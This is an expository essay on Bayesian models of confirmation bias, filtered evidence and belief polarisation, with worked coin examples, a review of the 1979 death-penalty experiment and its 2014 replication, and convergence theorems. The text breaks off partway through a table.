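# Confirmation bias, filtered evidence and belief polarisation in Bayesian models

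## Bayesian updating, confirmation bias and the meanings of polarisation

Belief polarisation occurs when people who already disagree move further apart after seeing the same evidence. The best-known demonstration is a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed research and both became more convinced of their original views. The usual explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret or remember evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. Judging that explanation requires knowing how unbiased people would have responded to the same evidence. To work this out, economists, psychologists and philosophers mostly use Bayes' rule, a rule of probability theory for revising beliefs.

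Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions about Perceptual Bias*, present a choice between two views, that people update by Bayes' rule or that they gather and absorb information selectively. Both may be true, because a person can apply Bayes' rule correctly to all the information she receives even if that information was selected before it reached her.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two norms that most Bayesians accept. The first is that credences should obey the laws of probability. The second is that when an agent receives evidence, she should set to zero her credence in every possibility the evidence rules out, then rescale the rest by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. Her credence in a claim before this update is her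 prior, and her credence afterwards is her posterior.

Suppose Ann has a coin that is either fair or biased to land heads 70% of the time, and she gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.5. Before the toss there are four possibilities: biased and heads (0.35), biased and tails (0.15), fair and heads (0.25), and fair and tails (0.25). When the coin lands heads, she rules out the two tails possibilities, which leaves 0.35 and 0.25. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives her a posterior of 0.35/0.60, or about 0.583, that the coin is biased.

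The same step is quicker in odds, where the odds on a claim are the credence in it divided by the credence in its negation. A credence of 0.5 is odds of 1, and a credence of 0.8 is odds of 4. Bayes' rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)]

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence E if the hypothesis H is true, divided by its probability if H is false. For heads the ratio is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, so Ann's odds rise from 1 to 1.4, which again gives a credence of 0.583. For tails the ratio is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which would have lowered her credence to 0.375.

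*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) bases its analysis on the fact that the likelihood ratio alone determines the direction in which a credence moves. The credence rises if the ratio is above 1, falls if it is below 1, and stays the same if it is exactly 1. The prior affects only how far the credence moves. Two Bayesians can therefore move in opposite directions only if they assign the evidence likelihood ratios on opposite sides of 1.

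### Total evidence and the martingale property

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the updating rule for a piece of evidence that "exhausts all the evidence you just received". This condition is the requirement of total evidence, and it covers how the evidence reached the agent as well as what the evidence is.

Suppose Ben also starts at 0.5, and a friend tosses the coin twice out of his sight. She has decided to report a head if there is one and otherwise to say nothing. She tells him that a toss landed heads. If Ben treats this as one ordinary toss, he multiplies his odds by 1.4 and arrives at 0.583. But if he knows her policy, he learns only that at least one of the two tosses landed heads, which has a probability of 0.91 with the biased coin and 0.75 with the fair one. The correct likelihood ratio is 0.91/0.75, about 1.21, and the correct posterior is 0.548. If she had said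 nothing, he could have inferred that both tosses landed tails, and the ratio of 0.09/0.25 would have taken him down to 0.265.

The friend's policy is a filter, a process that determines what part of the available evidence an agent updates on. Selection neglect is treating filtered evidence as if it were a random sample, as Ben does when he updates to 0.583.

A Bayesian must also satisfy the martingale property, which means that her expected future credence equals her present one. Before the toss, Ann gives heads a probability of 0.6, and she knows that heads would move her credence to 0.583 and tails would move it to 0.375. Her expected posterior is 0.6 × 0.583 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5, which is her present credence. She can be sure that her credence will change, but she cannot foresee that it will rise on average, because she would then have raised it already.

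This property still holds for an agent who allows for the filter. Ben's friend has a 0.83 chance of reporting a head, and if he knows her policy, his average posterior is 0.83 × 0.548 + 0.17 × 0.265 = 0.5. If he takes her report at face value and learns nothing from her silence, the average is 0.83 × 0.583 + 0.17 × 0.5 = 0.569. In that case Ben does not expect his probability that the coin is biased to rise, because he does not know about the filter, but anyone who does know about it can predict that it will rise on average.

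This matters for politics, where people can often predict which way a person's opinions will shift. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, observes that on standard Bayesian assumptions predictable polarisation must be irrational, and that differences in background beliefs or in whom people trust do not make it rational. A Bayesian account that shows only how two people might come to disagree more has not yet addressed predictable polarisation.

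### Search, interpretation and recall

Nickerson (1998) describes confirmation bias as a mostly unwitting selectivity in acquiring and using evidence, unlike the deliberate one-sidedness of a lawyer building a case. The bias does not require a motive, since people treat evidence one-sidedly even when they have no stake in the hypothesis they are testing.

The standard illustration of biased search is a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants see the triplet 2-4-6 and try to discover the rule behind it by proposing triplets of their own. Those who suspect "successive even numbers" tend to propose more successive even numbers, such as 8-10-12. If the real rule is "numbers increasing in size", the experimenter says yes, but would also have said yes if their guess had been right. The likelihood ratio between the two rules is therefore 1, and a Bayesian choosing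 between them would not change their beliefs. Proposing 3-5-7 would have distinguished the two rules. Nickerson calls the confirmation that participants receive partly illusory, and he reports an argument by Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom that much of what passes for confirmation bias is a failure to consider likelihood ratios. On that reading, the poor choice of test wastes an opportunity to learn, and participants become overconfident because they misread the answer.

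Biased interpretation means giving a piece of evidence a weight that depends on which side it favours. Nickerson reviews work by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn in which children and young adults interpreted identical evidence differently depending on whether it related to a theory they liked or one they did not. Her participants also showed biased recall, in that they tended to remember the evidence as more consistent with their theories than it had been.

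These tendencies need not occur together. Vedejová and Čavojová (2021), in *Confirmation bias in information search, interpretation, and memory recall*, measured all of them in the same 199 people across four controversial topics. The bias was most prevalent in search. It appeared in interpretation only for the more polarising topics, and they found none in recall. This is one sample, but it is a reason to be wary of inferring biased reasoning from evidence of selective reading.

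Search is a filter because it determines which evidence reaches the agent. Recall can also be a filter, as when a person remembers only the supporting half of what she read and later updates on her memories. In biased interpretation, by contrast, all the evidence reaches the agent, but she assigns the wrong likelihood ratio to some of it. Filtering can also involve more than one person. *Contrast bias, not confirmation bias, shapes daily impression updating* notes that confirmation can arise in conversation because people ask about what they expect to find and respondents tend to answer yes.

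Selective search is also compatible with good reasoning afterwards. Provided Ann takes a newspaper's slant into account, her expected posterior from reading it equals her prior, whichever newspaper she chooses. Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, go further and argue that preferring sources that lean towards one's own view can be the best policy. In their model, an agent with two hypotheses chooses among sources with different slants to minimise her chance of picking the wrong hypothesis. The best source is neutral when her credence is 0.5, and lies closer to the hypothesis she favours as she grows more confident. The result depends on every source being honest and on modelling the sources with quantum probability, in which different sources need not have a joint probability distribution. The model does not closely describe newspaper readers,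 but it shows that a lopsided search is not by itself proof of error.

### Divergence, polarisation and lasting disagreement

Divergence is a growing gap between two agents' credences, whichever way each one moves. It can happen between Bayesians who agree completely about what the evidence means. Suppose Ann's initial credence that the coin is biased is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.1, and both watch it land heads repeatedly.

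| Heads in a row | Ann | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Each head multiplies both sets of odds by 1.4, which shifts a credence near 0.5 further than one near 0 or 1. The gap between the two credences therefore widens at first and then almost disappears.

Polarisation requires the two credences to move in opposite directions as well as further apart. For example, Ann has a credence of 0.6 that a foreign coin favours heads, and Ben has a credence of 0.4. The coin has a crest on one face and a ship on the other, and they see it land crest up. Ann is sure that the crest is heads, so she multiplies her odds of 1.5 by 1.4 and her credence rises to 0.68. Ben is sure that the crest is tails, so he multiplies his odds by 0.6 and his credence falls to 0.29. The gap has grown from 0.20 to 0.39,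 although both of them have followed Bayes' rule.

A population can be full of such pairs without polarising as a whole. Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, distinguish pairwise polarisation, which is what happened to Ann and Ben, from population polarisation, a systematic tendency for people on each side to move further towards their own side. For example, suppose half of a crowd starts at 0.6 (the believers) and half at 0.4 (the sceptics), and half of each camp reads the crest as heads, so that readings of the crest are unrelated to opinions about the bias. After the toss the believers average 0.58 and the sceptics 0.38. Both averages fall a little, because a tail is stronger evidence than a head with this coin, and the gap between them narrows slightly. The camps will move apart only if the believers are mostly the people who take the crest for heads. Benoît and Dubra point out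 that most of the experiments use deliberately ambiguous evidence, which can legitimately push different people different ways. Polarised pairs are therefore not puzzling in those experiments, but the correlation between people's starting opinions and how they read the evidence is.

Limit disagreement is disagreement that remains after unlimited evidence. Ann and Ben had none about the ordinary coin, and theorems on the convergence of opinion extend this result to a wide class of cases, provided the evidence can distinguish between the hypotheses. If Ann and Ben disagree about who minted the coin, and every candidate would have minted the same coin, each toss has a likelihood ratio of 1 on that question, so even a million tosses will not change their opinions about it.

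### Why the literature seems to disagree with itself

Published answers to whether Bayesians can polarise range from "never" to "easily". In *Bayesian Polarization*, Danenberg (2026) attributes this apparent conflict largely to differing definitions of polarisation, and the published results support that explanation.

Some of the differences between papers are in vocabulary. Jern and colleagues use "divergence" for cases in which the stronger belief gets stronger and the weaker belief gets weaker, which is polarisation in the sense given above. They use "belief polarization" only when people with opposing views both grow more certain. Two people whose credences move from 0.9 and 0.7 to 0.95 and 0.6 therefore show divergence but not belief polarization. *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) counts two people as diverging even if their credences swap order, and as polarising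 only if they diverge and their credences move in opposite directions.

Other differences in how polarisation is defined do affect whether Bayesians can polarise. When a question has many possible answers on a scale, such as the best rate of tax, one can compare two people's average estimates or their whole distributions of credence. Dixit and Weibull offered examples of Bayesian polarisation in 2007, but Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff replied that only the averages move apart in those examples. They proved that the whole distributions cannot move apart on a single scale with finitely many values, in the sense that one person shifts credence towards higher values and the other towards lower ones. Danenberg then lets agents hold beliefs about several issues at once. Two Bayesians can polarise on every issue after a single public signal, and remain polarised after infinitely many, if their beliefs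 are compared issue by issue. If the comparison is instead about whether the truth lies high on several issues together, they can polarise after one signal but not in the limit. They cannot polarise at all under the most demanding comparison, which covers the whole joint distribution.

Polarisation can also depend on the time span considered. Bullock's *Partisan Bias and the Bayesian Ideal in the Study of Public Opinion* disputes the common claim that Bayesians must agree more as they learn, and that partisans who don't are therefore biased. The coin table is a small counterexample, at least for the first few tosses. In Benoît and Dubra's model, a population can keep showing polarisation even while its members' beliefs are converging in the long run.

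Confirmation bias also has more than one meaning. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) gives two formal definitions. The first is a failure of the martingale property: whichever hypothesis an agent favours, if her prior on it is high enough, her posterior is higher than her prior on average over the signals that the source really sends. Ben's selection neglect does not meet this definition, because it would push him towards "biased" even if he began as a sceptic. Under the second definition, an agent shows confirmation bias if one signal in each direction leaves her more confident than before. Noor and Yang show that either can occur without the other, so an experiment that detects one has not necessarily detected both.

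Can agents who follow Bayes' rule polarise, as pairs or as whole populations, and can their beliefs stay apart however much they learn? If so, does this happen only when their evidence is filtered, or also when they see all of it?

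## The capital punishment experiment and its replication

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, designed an experiment to test whether supporters and opponents of the death penalty would accept the findings they liked, discount the others, and become more extreme. The two sides disagree about morality and about a factual question, whether executions deter murder.

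### The 1979 experiment

Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment in *Does Counter-attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* and described the original procedure in an appendix. Lord and colleagues first surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates in class about their attitudes to capital punishment, whether they thought it deterred crime, and whether they thought the research supported their views. They then chose 48 students with strong and consistent opinions, 24 in favour of the death penalty and 24 against.

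Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. The studies also differed in method, with one comparing neighbouring states with and without the death penalty and the other comparing crime rates before and after states adopted it. The experimenters varied which method went with which finding and which finding came first, so a preference for one method could not explain a difference between supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

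For each study, the student:

1. read a card giving only the result, then rated on a scale from -8 to 8 how far it had changed her attitude to capital punishment and her belief in deterrence;
2. read about the method and the criticisms of it, then rated from -8 to 8 how well the researchers had conducted the study and how convincing it was;
3. wrote a short essay explaining her answers; and
4. rated the changes in her attitude and belief again.

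The criticisms were ordinary. In the version that Guess and Coppock later used, critics of the comparison between states say that a different set of states might have given the opposite result. The researchers reply that they tried a different set and found much the same thing.

Each camp preferred the study that agreed with it. Proponents gave the pro-deterrence study an average rating of 1.5 for how well the researchers had done their work, and the anti-deterrence study -1.6. Opponents gave them -2.1 and -0.3, rating both poorly but the pro-deterrence study lower. Lord and colleagues called this pattern biased assimilation. By the end, proponents reported that their attitudes had moved 1.5 points towards the death penalty, and opponents reported that theirs had moved 1.7 points against it. Their beliefs about deterrence also moved apart, with proponents shifting 1.4 points towards believing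 in a deterrent effect and opponents 1.8 points away from it. At face value, these changes are population polarisation.

The students had answered differently after reading only the results. The pro-deterrence result moved proponents by 1.3 and opponents by 0.4, both towards the death penalty. The anti-deterrence result moved proponents by 0.7 and opponents by 0.9, both away from it. They reported moving against a study's findings only after reading the details and criticisms. The anti-deterrence study then moved proponents 0.7 towards the death penalty, and the pro-deterrence study moved opponents 0.9 away from it, by their own reports. The philosopher Thomas Kelly has defended the extra scrutiny behind this reversal as reasonable.

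The two camps had already begun to diverge after reading only the results, because each shifted its beliefs more in response to the study that supported its view. This can happen, for example, if proponents give the pro-deterrence study a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of deterrence and the anti-deterrence study a ratio of 2/3, while opponents give them 1.5 and 1/2. Each study on its own moves both camps in the same direction, but together they multiply the proponents' odds by 1.33 and the opponents' odds by 0.75, so the camps polarise. If a reader thought the studies equally strong, she would give them ratios such as 2 and 1/2, and her odds would not change.

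### The 2014 replication

In 2014, Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They kept the original wording apart from details such as dates and graphs, and they report the results in their appendix. The new data look very similar to the old when analysed in the original way.

| Average on the -8 to 8 scale | 1979 proponents | 1979 opponents | 2014 proponents | 2014 opponents |
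|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of pro-deterrence study | 1.5 | -2.1 | 4.0 | -0.6 |
| Quality of anti-deterrence study | -1.6 | -0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reported attitude change, pro-deterrence result only | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 | -0.4 |
| Reported attitude change, anti-deterrence result only | -0.7 | -0.9 | 0.2 | -2.7 |
| Reported attitude change, after both studies in full | 1.5 | -1.7 | 2.6 | -3.1 |
| Reported change in belief in deterrence, after both in full | 1.4 | -1.8 | 2.8 | -3.5 |

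The reported shifts were larger in 2014, perhaps only because participants answered with on-screen sliders. More importantly, the two camps' attitudes no longer moved in parallel after participants saw the results alone. Opponents reported moving slightly against the death penalty after a result in its favour, and proponents slightly towards it after a result against it. Their beliefs about deterrence still moved in the direction of each result, but barely when the result was unwelcome.

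Guess and Coppock therefore accept that the 1979 findings replicate. They dispute what the findings show, because the experiment had no control condition and relied on people's own reports of how their views had changed.

### The missing control condition

All 48 students in the 1979 experiment read both studies. There was no comparison group that read nothing or something uninformative, so nobody knows how the students' views would have changed without the evidence. Asking committed people to think and write about the death penalty might strengthen their opinions whatever they read. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, offer data supporting this explanation and conclude that engagement with the topic produces the effect in such experiments.

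Guess and Coppock define the effect of evidence on a person as the difference between the attitude she would express after seeing it and the attitude she would express without it. Backlash is an effect in the direction opposite to the evidence, as when evidence that the death penalty deters crime lowers her support for it. Nobody can observe both attitudes in the same person, but random assignment lets researchers estimate the average effect for a group.

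The 118 people in the replication were part of a larger experiment, which had 686 participants according to *Errata*, a list of corrections to the published article. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned each participant in the larger experiment to read one of six pairs of reports, drawn from reports that supported deterrence, contradicted it or were inconclusive. Moving from two contrary reports to two supportive ones raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among proponents and opponents alike. Support for the death penalty moved less, by 0.68 points among proponents and 0.23 among opponents, and neither of the estimates behind the opponents' figure is statistically significant.

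These results are evidence against backlash, but they do not establish what mixed evidence does. In the example with likelihood ratios, both camps moved towards each study's conclusion and still polarised after reading both. But that pattern requires each camp to respond more strongly to the evidence it likes, and Guess and Coppock's participants did the reverse. Each report against deterrence lowered proponents' belief in deterrence by 0.36 points, while each report supporting it raised their belief by only 0.12. Among opponents, a report supporting deterrence raised belief by 0.31 points and a report against it lowered belief by 0.20.

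A more direct test compares people who read one report on each side with those who read two inconclusive reports. The 1979 hypothesis implies that mixed reports should raise belief in deterrence among proponents and lower it among opponents. Guess and Coppock estimate that this belief was about 0.3 points higher after mixed reports in both camps, although only the opponents' difference is statistically significant. Support for the death penalty was also slightly higher in both camps, but neither difference is statistically significant. The test is imperfect because those who read the inconclusive reports also spent time thinking about the death penalty, and this experiment had no group that read nothing.

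Guess and Coppock's experiment on gun control did have such a group. They ran it on a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando. Evidence in either direction barely changed an index of people's policy views. On the single question of whether gun laws should be stricter, evidence against gun control reduced support among proponents by about 8 percentage points and had no clear effect on opponents.

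In their other experiment, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Compared with people who saw one video on each side, those who saw two in favour of an increase wanted a higher minimum wage and those who saw two against it wanted a lower one. The differences were $0.60 and $0.70 respectively among initial opponents, and $1.40 and $1.70 among initial proponents. Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimates had the expected sign, and 11 were statistically significant. In the wage and death-penalty experiments, the effects were smaller but still present at least ten days later.

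An average effect in the right direction can hide individuals who moved the other way. In the minimum-wage experiment, opinions were more spread out after one of the four mixed pairings of videos than after neutral videos. Backlash would produce this, but so would a shift in which everyone moved in the right direction and some moved much further than others.

Dan Kahan of the Cultural Cognition Project, which studies how values affect people's views of facts, argues that Mechanical Turk samples do not support valid inferences about motivated reasoning. His objection applies to the death-penalty and wage experiments but not to the gun-control experiment, where the effects were weakest. He would also have to account for the Mechanical Turk participants who reproduced the 1979 results when Guess and Coppock used the 1979 method.

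### Reported change and measured change

Lord and colleagues asked students how much their views had changed, rather than measuring those views again at the end and calculating the difference. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, compared the two approaches in four studies. People who read essays about capital punishment reported that their attitudes had polarised, especially if those attitudes were extreme to begin with. But when Miller and colleagues measured attitudes before and after, they found no polarisation. People who read about affirmative action did not report any polarisation. People who said they had become more extreme did not go on to write particularly strong essays about their views.

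Gerber and Green describe a similar split in experiments that Munro and Ditto published in 1997, where people read scientific evidence about stereotypes of gay people. Participants' reports of how their views had changed showed polarisation, but their answers before and after reading the evidence did not. Kuhn and Lao count people as genuinely polarised only if they move from a moderate position to an extreme one, not if they start out neutral and become moderate. They found that such polarisation is "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence.

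It is unclear why people would report changes that do not show up in their answers. When asked how a study changed their minds, they may use the question to say which side they are on. But measured change has a weakness too, because someone who starts at the end of a scale has no room to become more extreme. Among Guess and Coppock's participants who read mixed reports, opponents finished at an average of 1.8 out of 7 on support for the death penalty, so it would have been hard to detect if their attitudes had hardened further. Belief in deterrence is a better test because the averages were 2.5 for opponents and 5.1 for proponents. The comparison with inconclusive reports showed no polarisation on that measure either.

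Guess and Coppock treat the lack of a control condition as the more serious problem. When they looked only at people who had read mixed reports, they got different answers about polarisation depending on whether they used self-reported or measured change. When they compared randomly assigned groups, people moved towards the evidence on both measures.

### How common is opposite movement?

According to Guess and Coppock's appendix, no replication of the 1979 experiment that measured attitudes directly has found polarisation, but Gerber and Green cite one capital punishment study, by Pomerantz and colleagues in 1995, as a contrary result. They found only two other experiments with before-and-after measures that seemed to support polarisation, and neither is strong. In one, published by Batson in 1975, Christians became firmer in their faith after accepting an invented report of archaeological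 evidence against the Resurrection, while non-believers became more sceptical. There were 11 believers and 8 non-believers. In the other, by Liberman and Chaiken, women read about a supposed link between coffee and breast disease. Both coffee drinkers and non-drinkers became more convinced of the link after reading a study that supported it. Anomalously, non-drinkers also became more convinced after reading a study that disputed it, although they had no coffee habit to defend.

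Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, provide better evidence for polarisation. They found that attitudes strengthened between a first and a second measurement, most of all among people with strong prior views and a sophisticated knowledge of politics. Measuring attitudes twice answers the complaint about self-reports, but it does not rule out Kuhn and Lao's explanation, because thinking about a political issue might by itself strengthen people's attitudes. Experiments on other topics, such as Plous's on technological accidents and Darley and Gross's on judgements of a child's ability, raise further questions about how people interpret ambiguous evidence.

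Research on factual corrections has a similar history. Guess and Coppock describe a 2010 study by Nyhan and Reifler in which corrections to news stories, including one about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, strengthened some readers' false beliefs. Wood and Porter later ran 36 versions of that design on different issues and found the effect in only one. A finding about vaccines has held up better. In two studies, correcting a misperception made people already wary of vaccination less willing to vaccinate.

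Most other evidence suggests that people on both sides usually change their views in the same direction. Coppock (2016) analysed 20 persuasion experiments and found small changes towards the information, with no subgroup moving away from it. Miske, Schweitzer and Horne (2019), in *What information shapes and shifts people's attitudes about capital punishment?*, gave 405 people either statistics or moral arguments against the death penalty. Agreement with three common reasons for supporting it fell in both groups, and fell further in the statistics group. The advantage of statistics over moral arguments did not depend on people's initial beliefs. The experiment had no untreated group. All its evidence opposed the death penalty, so it tests for backlash, not the 1979 claim about mixed evidence.

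Outside the laboratory, Gerber and Green also studied how Americans rated their presidents between 1953 and 1988. Democrats and Republicans gave very different ratings, but the yearly changes in the two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.77. If partisans had responded to the news in opposite ways, the correlation would have been negative.

Benoît and Dubra see more experimental support for polarisation, saying that "many, though not all" experiments have found it. The two assessments are partly about different things, since one reader may count an experiment that relies on self-reported changes in belief as a finding of polarisation and another may not. The better-controlled evidence does not support the claim that people normally respond to opposing evidence by moving in opposite directions.

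### Why people rate congenial studies higher

The preference for congenial evidence has held up much better. It appeared in the original experiment, the replication and the work of Miller and colleagues. Edwards and Smith (1996), who call it the prior belief effect, also describe it among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Researchers still dispute whether it is a bias. Ditto and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, combined many experiments on partisan bias and found similar levels among liberals and conservatives. Baron and Jost objected that the experiments measure rational Bayesian updating instead of bias, but Ditto, Chen and colleagues (2019) contest this.

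Gerber and Green explain how a Bayesian could find a study unconvincing and still learn from it. They represent a person's opinion as a best estimate with a margin of uncertainty, and assume that a study's finding equals the truth plus random error. Bayes' rule then gives:

new estimate = old estimate + (finding - old estimate) × s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the person's prior opinion, and e is the standard deviation of the study's error. Suppose Carla thinks the death penalty reduces murders by 10% and Dan thinks it has no effect, and each has an s of 3 percentage points. They both read a study that estimates a 5% increase, with an e of 4 points. The study's weight is 9/25, or 0.36. Carla's estimate falls from a 10% reduction to a 4.6% reduction, and Dan's moves from no effect to a 1.8% increase.

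Both are now less uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The study's finding is 1.3 standard deviations from Dan's new estimate, so he considers it plausible. It is four standard deviations from Carla's, so she considers it almost certainly wrong. Yet the study changed her estimate three times as much as his and brought their estimates closer together. A low rating for an unwelcome study is therefore not evidence that the reader ignored it.

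This account relies on differences in prior opinion, and some of the experiments that Gerber and Green review support it. Koehler gave people preconceptions about fictitious scientific issues, in which they presumably had no personal stake, and they still rated studies higher when the results agreed with those preconceptions. Other experiments are harder to reconcile with it. Kunda selected coffee drinkers and non-drinkers who had roughly the same prior opinion about the health risks of coffee, and the women who drank it were less convinced by evidence that it was harmful to women. Schuette and Fazio found a high correlation between people's attitudes to the death penalty and their ratings of research on it, except among those who expected the experimenters to compare their ratings with an expert panel's. If the ratings had reflected honest and careful assessment, the prospect of a check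 should have made little difference.

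## Theorems that shared evidence brings Bayesians together

In the worked death-penalty example, proponents and opponents polarised because they gave the same two studies different likelihood ratios. Several theorems show that Bayesians have little room to polarise if they agree on how probable the evidence would be under each possible answer. They are the strongest Bayesian case against polarisation, but each depends on assumptions that real disputes may not satisfy.

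### Two hypotheses

Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about a hypothesis H but agree on how probable the evidence would be if H were true and if H were false, so they use the same likelihood ratio, L. If Ann's prior odds are a and Ben's are b, Bayes' rule gives them posterior odds of aL and bL. L alone determines whether a credence rises or falls, so the evidence cannot raise one credence and lower the other, and Ann and Ben cannot polarise.

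The same reasoning applies to a long series of findings, because Ann and Ben can treat the series as one large piece of evidence. If Ann starts out more confident than Ben, she also stays more confident, because the ratio between their odds is a/b before the evidence and aL/bL afterwards, which is the same number.

### Questions with more than two answers

Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff (2011), in *Polarization and Ambiguity*, extend this result to questions whose answers lie on a scale, such as the best tax rate. They compare beliefs by stochastic dominance. Carla's belief is lower than Dan's in this sense if, for every point on the scale, she gives no more credence than he does to the answers above it, and for at least one point she gives less. A person's belief moves down if her posterior is lower than her prior in the same sense. Two people polarise if the lower belief moves down and the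 higher one moves up, or if only one of these moves happens and the other belief stays the same.

The theorem assumes that the question has finitely many answers on a single scale, that two people give some credence to the same set of answers, and that they agree on how probable the evidence is under each answer. Under these assumptions, they cannot polarise if they both follow Bayes' rule.

The proof starts from the two ends of the scale. Bayes' rule multiplies a person's credence in each answer by the probability of the evidence under that answer, then divides by the overall probability she gave the evidence. Suppose Carla's belief has moved down and Dan's has moved up.

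1. Carla's credence in the lowest answer cannot have fallen, and her credence in the highest cannot have risen. The evidence must therefore be at least as probable under the lowest answer as under the highest.
2. For Dan the reverse holds, so the evidence must be at least as probable under the highest answer as under the lowest.
3. The two probabilities must then be equal, and they must also equal the overall probability that each person gave the evidence. Neither person has changed their credence in the lowest or the highest answer.
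4. Because Carla and Dan gave the evidence the same overall probability, they multiply their credence in any given answer by the same factor. For the second-lowest answer, Carla's credence cannot have fallen and Dan's cannot have risen, so the factor is 1.
5. Repeating step 4 up the scale shows that neither belief has moved at all, which contradicts the starting assumption.

The proof does not depend on Carla starting lower than Dan, so it rules out shifts of their whole distributions in opposite directions, whether toward or away from each other.

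Averages can behave differently. Suppose the best tax rate is 20%, 30% or 40%, and Carla and Dan see evidence that is four times as probable if the best rate is 20% or 40% as if it is 30%.

| Best tax rate | Carla before | Carla after | Dan before | Dan after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Average estimate | 27.0% | 25.2% | 33.0% | 34.8% |

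If a survey collected a single estimate from each of them, the results would show polarisation. But Carla has also become more confident that the best rate is 40%, so her belief as a whole has not moved down. The examples that Dixit and Weibull offered as Bayesian polarisation have the same weakness.

The assumption that both people take the same answers seriously is essential. If Carla had ruled out 40% and Dan had ruled out 20%, and each had split their credence evenly between the other two rates, the same evidence would have polarised them by any definition, raising both Carla's credence in 20% and Dan's credence in 40% from 0.5 to 0.8.

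The other assumptions matter too. The proof moves up the scale one answer at a time, and Danenberg notes that nobody has settled whether the result holds for a continuous scale. Polarisation becomes possible if the question has several dimensions or if people disagree about the likelihoods. Baliga and colleagues suggest that people sometimes disagree about the likelihoods in four earlier models of polarisation, and they call this a "common, if unsurprising" source. They also show that polarisation can arise among people who dislike unknown probabilities.

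### When the gap grows

People who agree on the likelihoods can still move further apart, as Ann and Ben did in the first few tosses of their coin. If Ann's credence in H is 0.50 and Ben's is 0.05, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises them to 0.80 and 0.17, and the gap grows from 0.45 to 0.63. Because they agree on the likelihoods, the ratio of their odds stays fixed, and the gap is widest when their credences are equally far from 0.5 on opposite sides. Evidence widens the gap as the credences approach that position and narrows it as they move past it.

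This difference between divergence and polarisation matters for an argument by Brody and colleagues that the confirmation bias Lord, Ross and Lepper reported in 1979 is consistent with Bayesian updating, and so cannot count as irrational. The argument builds on Brody's *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* (2022), which calls a person with a very strong prior a "tenacious Bayesian". In one of its simulations, people who start 99% confident in the wrong one of two options have hardly changed their minds after two years of contrary evidence.

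Tenacity explains why someone barely changes her credence in response to evidence, but not why she would become more confident in the hypothesis the evidence counts against. If a person has a credence of 0.99 in one of two hypotheses and sees evidence that favours the other by 4 to 1, her credence falls to 0.96, and no prior would make it rise.

Brody and colleagues also simulate two people considering a question with options numbered 1 to 5. One gives option 2 a credence of 0.96, the other gives option 4 a credence of 0.96, and each divides the remaining 0.04 equally among the other options. Both then see the same noisy evidence, which favours option 3. The distance between their beliefs, measured as an angle calculated from the square roots of their credences, can grow before it shrinks.

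The reason is easier to see without the noise. At an early stage in this model, the evidence is about 1.6 times as probable under option 3 as under options 2 and 4, and about a quarter as probable under options 1 and 5. The first person's credence in option 2 then rises from 0.960 to 0.969, and her average falls from 2.05 to 2.04. The changes in the second person's beliefs mirror hers. Each becomes slightly surer of their favourite because they lose more credence in the outlying options than they gain in option 3.

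The averages therefore polarise very slightly, but further evidence reverses the effect. It does not meet the definition used by Baliga and colleagues, because the first person's credence in option 1 has also fallen. The students in the 1979 experiment reported much larger shifts, in opposite directions, in their belief that the death penalty deters murder. If that is a yes-or-no question, people who agree on the likelihoods cannot move in opposite directions on it. A Bayesian explanation would need to account for why the two camps gave the studies different likelihood ratios, whereas everyone in the simulation uses the same ones. The argument by Brody and colleagues does refute the view that a widening gap proves irrationality.

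Brody acknowledges that the distance between the two people shrinks on average, although this can be very slow. In a similar simulation with a weak signal, the distance tended to grow for some 40 years in about half of the runs, and across all runs it typically took about 100 years to halve. When he made the signal eleven times stronger, the distance typically halved within two years.

### What each person expects of the other

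In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove that two people who disagree will each calculate, using their own probabilities, that shared evidence will on average shrink the gap between their beliefs. They assume that there are two hypotheses, that neither person is certain which is true, that each knows the other's prior, and that they agree on the likelihoods.

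Suppose Ann gives H a probability of 0.50 and Ben gives it 0.05, and they are about to see a signal that is correct 80% of the time whether H is true or false.

| Signal | Ann's posterior | Ben's posterior | Gap | Ann's probability of this signal | Ben's probability of this signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For H | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
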